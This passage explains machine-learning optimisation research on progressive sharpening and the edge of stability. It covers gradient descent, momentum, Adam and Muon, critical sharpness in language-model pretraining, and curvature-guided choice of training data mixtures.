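It is difficult to choose a step size η that keeps λ_max below 2/η, because λ_max usually rises during training. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. They studied full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. When they trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, λ_max rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping λ_max below 2/η throughout training would require η to be less than about 0.0009.

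Experiments showed less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, but did not explain why sharpening happens. With cross-entropy loss, λ_max usually falls again at the end of training, because the curvature of the loss shrinks as predictions become more confident.

To see what happens at the limit, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 images with η = 0.01. Once λ_max passed the limit of 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and the oscillations grew as they would on a quadratic loss. After about 215 steps, the loss spiked. On a quadratic it would have kept rising, but here it soon began to fall again. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss fell unevenly while λ_max stayed at or just above 200.

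A further test showed that the step size was holding λ_max down. After a network had reached the edge with η = 2/200, Cohen and colleagues reduced η to 2/300. Its λ_max immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit of 300.

Very small steps can keep the largest eigenvalue below the stability limit, but training then takes longer. In one example with cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay below the limit and 1,000 steps with a larger one.

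### How training stabilises itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why gradient descent does not diverge at the edge. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector q, and let ∇S be the gradient of λ_max, which points in the direction where sharpness increases fastest. The gradient of the loss at the displaced point is approximately

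g + λ_max x q + ½x²∇S,

where g is the gradient without the displacement. The middle term changes sign each time the weights cross the valley, so its effects on successive steps largely cancel. The last term does not change sign, because x² is always positive. Gradient descent subtracts it at every step, which moves the weights towards lower sharpness.

Let y be the amount by which λ_max exceeds 2/η. Near the edge, Damian and colleagues derive the approximate rules

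next x = −(1 + ηy)x
next y = y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary training increases sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. The rules produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, λ_max rises by about ηα per step.
2. When λ_max passes 2/η, the oscillations in x start to grow.
3. When x exceeds √(2α/β) in size, λ_max starts to fall.
4. When λ_max drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle begins again.

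Over many steps, gradient descent therefore behaves roughly as if it were minimising the loss subject to the constraint λ_max ≤ 2/η. The theory assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit and takes progressive sharpening as given, so it explains why λ_max stops at 2/η but not why it rises.

The two-weight network shows the stabilising part of the cycle. With η = 0.1 and a start at (4.6, 0.25), near a minimum with λ_max of about 21.2, the output error r begins at 0.15, changes sign at every step, and grows to about 0.90 in size after 21 steps. As described earlier, these steps also reduce the imbalance u² − v², which moves the weights along the valley towards flatter minima. Once λ_max at the nearby minimum is low enough, the oscillations die out, and descent settles where λ_max is about 18.7. The start at (10, 0.101) was too far above the limit for this to happen. This network has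 no progressive sharpening, so the cycle does not repeat.

### Momentum and Adam

Many optimisers use momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. In Adam, this average is 1 − β₁ times the newest gradient plus β₁ times the previous average. When the weights jump back and forth across a valley, successive gradients partly cancel in the average, so training can remain stable at greater curvature.

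To find the new limit, suppose the displacement along an eigenvector alternates between x and −x without growing or shrinking. The gradient alternates between λx and −λx, and the running average is (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) times the current gradient. To get from x to −x, a step must cover a distance of 2x, so

η × (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) × λx = 2x, which gives λ = 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η).

The limit is 38/η for the usual value β₁ = 0.9. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) derives it from the general stability condition for recurrences of this kind.

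The limit depends on how the optimiser applies momentum. In Polyak's version, which adds each new gradient without scaling it down, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. In Nesterov's version, it is about 1.36/η for the same β. Cohen and colleagues found that λ_max rose to the limit in both cases and then levelled off.

Adam also divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Let P be the diagonal matrix of these divisors. The limit of 38/η then applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of

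P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2).

The preconditioned Hessian has the same form as the corrected Hessian in adaptive sharpness, but it uses the optimiser's step sizes instead of the sizes of the weights. Suppose one weight has curvature 1,000 and a divisor of 10, and another has curvature 10 and a divisor of 0.01. Their preconditioned curvatures are 100 and 1,000, so the second weight becomes unstable first as η increases, although its raw curvature is a hundred times smaller.

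*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) confirmed the limit in experiments with full-batch Adam, where the preconditioned sharpness typically settled at about 38/η. Raw λ_max usually kept rising, because Adam can enter a steeper region and increase its divisors to compensate. So for Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, raw λ_max has no fixed ceiling at a given learning rate. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) links sudden jumps in the loss to the preconditioned sharpness crossing Adam's limit.

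Weight decay lowers the limit slightly, as it does for plain gradient descent. Kalra and colleagues show that for AdamW the limit is (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where γ is the decay coefficient.

### Do language models train at the edge?

Language models train on small batches of text, and the curvature differs from one batch to the next. This can make training unstable even when the average curvature is below the limit. Suppose η = 0.1 and the curvature in some direction is 0 for half the batches and 30 for the rest. The average is 15, below the limit of 20. But each step multiplies the displacement by 1 or −2, so the squared displacement grows on average by a factor of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

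Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore tested for instability directly instead of comparing an eigenvalue with a fixed number. They took more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its second-order approximation and ran the optimiser on it at several learning rates. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge of stability if the lowest learning rate at which the weights diverged was close to the one used in the real run.

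Negative curvature makes a quadratic model diverge at every learning rate, so the model needed an extra term to cancel that curvature. After warmup, the initial phase of training in which the learning rate rises, the most negative eigenvalue was typically less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one.

The edge of stability was common but not universal. In the smallest model tested, training spent more of the run there with batches of 512 or 1,024 texts than with batches of 256. Training could also leave the edge when the learning rate fell. After a moderate drop it sometimes returned, but after a large one it stayed in the stable regime for the rest of the run.

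Some runs went far beyond the edge of stability. In the run with a peak learning rate of 0.04, the learning rate in use was about ten times the level at which the quadratic model becomes unstable. Training itself did not diverge, but the final loss was worse than at lower learning rates.

### Critical sharpness

Critical sharpness, the substitute that Kalra and colleagues propose for large models, needs no Hessian-vector products. They take the direction of the optimiser's next step and find the smallest learning rate η_c at which a step in that direction would increase the loss. Critical sharpness is

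λ_c = 2/η_c.

The search for η_c starts from a guess and doubles or halves it until one learning rate lowers the loss and another, twice as large, raises it. It then halves the interval between the two about four times. If the initial guess is the previous estimate, the search takes five or six forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch to compute the loss.

On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent has a critical sharpness of

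λ_c = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. This is the curvature along the gradient, so it cannot exceed λ_max, and it equals λ_max when the gradient points along the top eigenvector. It can be much smaller. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 10 and 1 and gradient (0.01, 0.1), critical sharpness is only 1.09.

Kalra and colleagues saw this difference in a small network trained with full-batch gradient descent. λ_max rose gradually towards 2/η, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to that limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. In a transformer with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness more closely. Both fell as the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant, and rose when it decayed.

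They then measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Its main training stage used 4 trillion tokens, and a later mid-training stage used 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then rose through both stages. The learning rate was falling for most of this time, which raises the stability limit and lets the sharpness grow.

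These measurements support progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but they do not show that OLMo-2 trained at the edge. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the limit. They also lacked Adam's saved running averages, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights held fixed.

### Using curvature to choose training data

Further training on a narrow subject can make a model worse at other things. Kalra and colleagues adapted critical sharpness to study this. They take the update direction from one loss, such as the loss on mathematics text, and measure how far the model can move in that direction before a different loss increases. A high relative critical sharpness means even a small step increases the other loss.

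One experiment used steps for OLMo-2 computed from mixtures of mathematics text and general web text from its original training data. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for the web text was about ten times that for the other tasks, so the model could take only small steps without getting worse at predicting web text. When the mixture was nearly all web text, the mathematics tasks limited the step size instead. The relative sharpness curves crossed at about 70% web text, so that mixture should allow the largest learning rate without harming any of the tasks.

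To test this, they trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but these settings reduced scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best compromise was about 60% web text with a learning rate of 0.00003, close to the prediction. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one pair of subjects. A similar prediction of 60% for OLMo-2's full mid-training mixture, which contained 47% web text, has not been tested.

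### The disagreement over Muon

Muon is an optimiser that developers increasingly use for language models. It treats each layer's averaged gradient as a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon steps along UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Papers from 2026 reach apparently conflicting conclusions about whether Muon trains at an edge of stability.

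Many optimisers are versions of gradient descent that use a different norm, or measure of a step's length. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) argue that these optimisers also operate at the edge of stability if we measure sharpness using the optimiser's own norm. The generalised sharpness for a norm is the largest value of dᵀHd over all steps d of length 1 in that norm. The ordinary norm gives λ_max, and a norm weighted by Adam's divisors gives the preconditioned sharpness. For Muon, the length of a step is the largest singular value of the step in any layer.

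In the two-weight network, each layer is a 1-by-1 matrix, so this length is the larger of the two changes. The generalised sharpness at a minimum is (u + v)², which is 4 at (1, 1) and 102.01 at (10, 0.1).

Islamov and colleagues tested spectral gradient descent, the method on which Muon is based, without momentum and with the full training set at every step. In small image classifiers and a small transformer, generalised sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or slightly above it. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, λ_max remained far below 2/η. They also tested a version closer to Muon, whose steps do not shrink with the gradient. For this version, they divided the generalised sharpness by the gradient's size (the sum of its singular values), and the result again stayed near 2/η. Generalised sharpness has no exact formula, so they searched for the maximum from several random starting points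 and may have underestimated it.

In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this picture holds for language models trained on small batches. They mostly used Muon without momentum. In a model with 130 million weights, generalised sharpness still approached 2/η, but two other signs of the edge of stability no longer coincided with this.

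The first is the point at which a step stops lowering the loss on average. It depends on the curvature along the steps Muon takes. This curvature was well below the generalised sharpness and hovered around a lower threshold, 2ρ/η, where ρ measures how well the noisy batch step agrees with the gradient for all the data. The curvature also hovered around this threshold in a model with a billion weights.

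The other sign is the direction of successive steps. For gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, each step at the limit exactly reverses the previous one, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1. In the 130-million-weight model, the median cosine was between −0.048 and −0.032, so successive steps were almost at right angles. With a momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was 0.712. Part of the difference from −1 comes from using a one-weight example as the comparison, since gradient descent with many weights can also move in other directions while it oscillates in the steepest one.

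Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through training two models. The loss rose at first, but both models finished with a lower validation loss than those that kept the original rate. Temporarily going beyond the point of balance can therefore be useful.

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*. They trained a small network on part of CIFAR-10 using Muon with a momentum of 0.9 and the full training set at each step. They treated Muon like Adam, writing its step as M multiplied by a matrix and using that matrix to precondition the Hessian. The largest preconditioned eigenvalue rose well above the expected limit of 3.8/η, yet training did not diverge.

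These results are compatible because the preconditioned eigenvalue can be much larger than the generalised sharpness. Suppose the curvature is 1 in every direction, and the gradient for a 2-by-2 weight matrix has singular values 1 and 0.01. Muon multiplies the weaker direction by 100 to give both the same strength, so the preconditioned eigenvalue is 100. A step with both singular values equal to 1 has length 1 in Muon's norm and gives dᵀHd = 2. Dividing by the gradient's size, 1.01, gives a generalised sharpness of only 1.98.

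Without momentum, the preconditioned eigenvalue is always at least as large as the other measure. If a step's largest singular value is 1, its squared length under the preconditioner is at most the sum of the gradient's singular values, so dividing by the squared length gives a result at least as large as dividing by the sum. The other measure can therefore stay near its limit while the preconditioned eigenvalue is far above that limit. Čović and colleagues suspect that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the steepest preconditioned directions, and they leave Muon's true stability limit as an open question.

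Even generalised sharpness may not give a single limit. On a quadratic loss, Islamov and colleagues prove that descent always converges when generalised sharpness is below 2/η, but above 2/η they prove divergence only from certain starting points. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (Zaika and Shumaylov, 2026) shows that, for any smooth norm that does not come from an inner product, some quadratic loss has a whole region of starting points from which descent still converges above 2/η. The ordinary and Adam norms do come from inner products, so this result does not cover them.

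In one two-weight example, the limit corresponds to a step size of 4/3. For step sizes between 4/3 and 2, some starting directions lead to convergence and others to divergence. About a third of those tested converged. Muon's norm is not smooth, so the theorem does not cover it directly.
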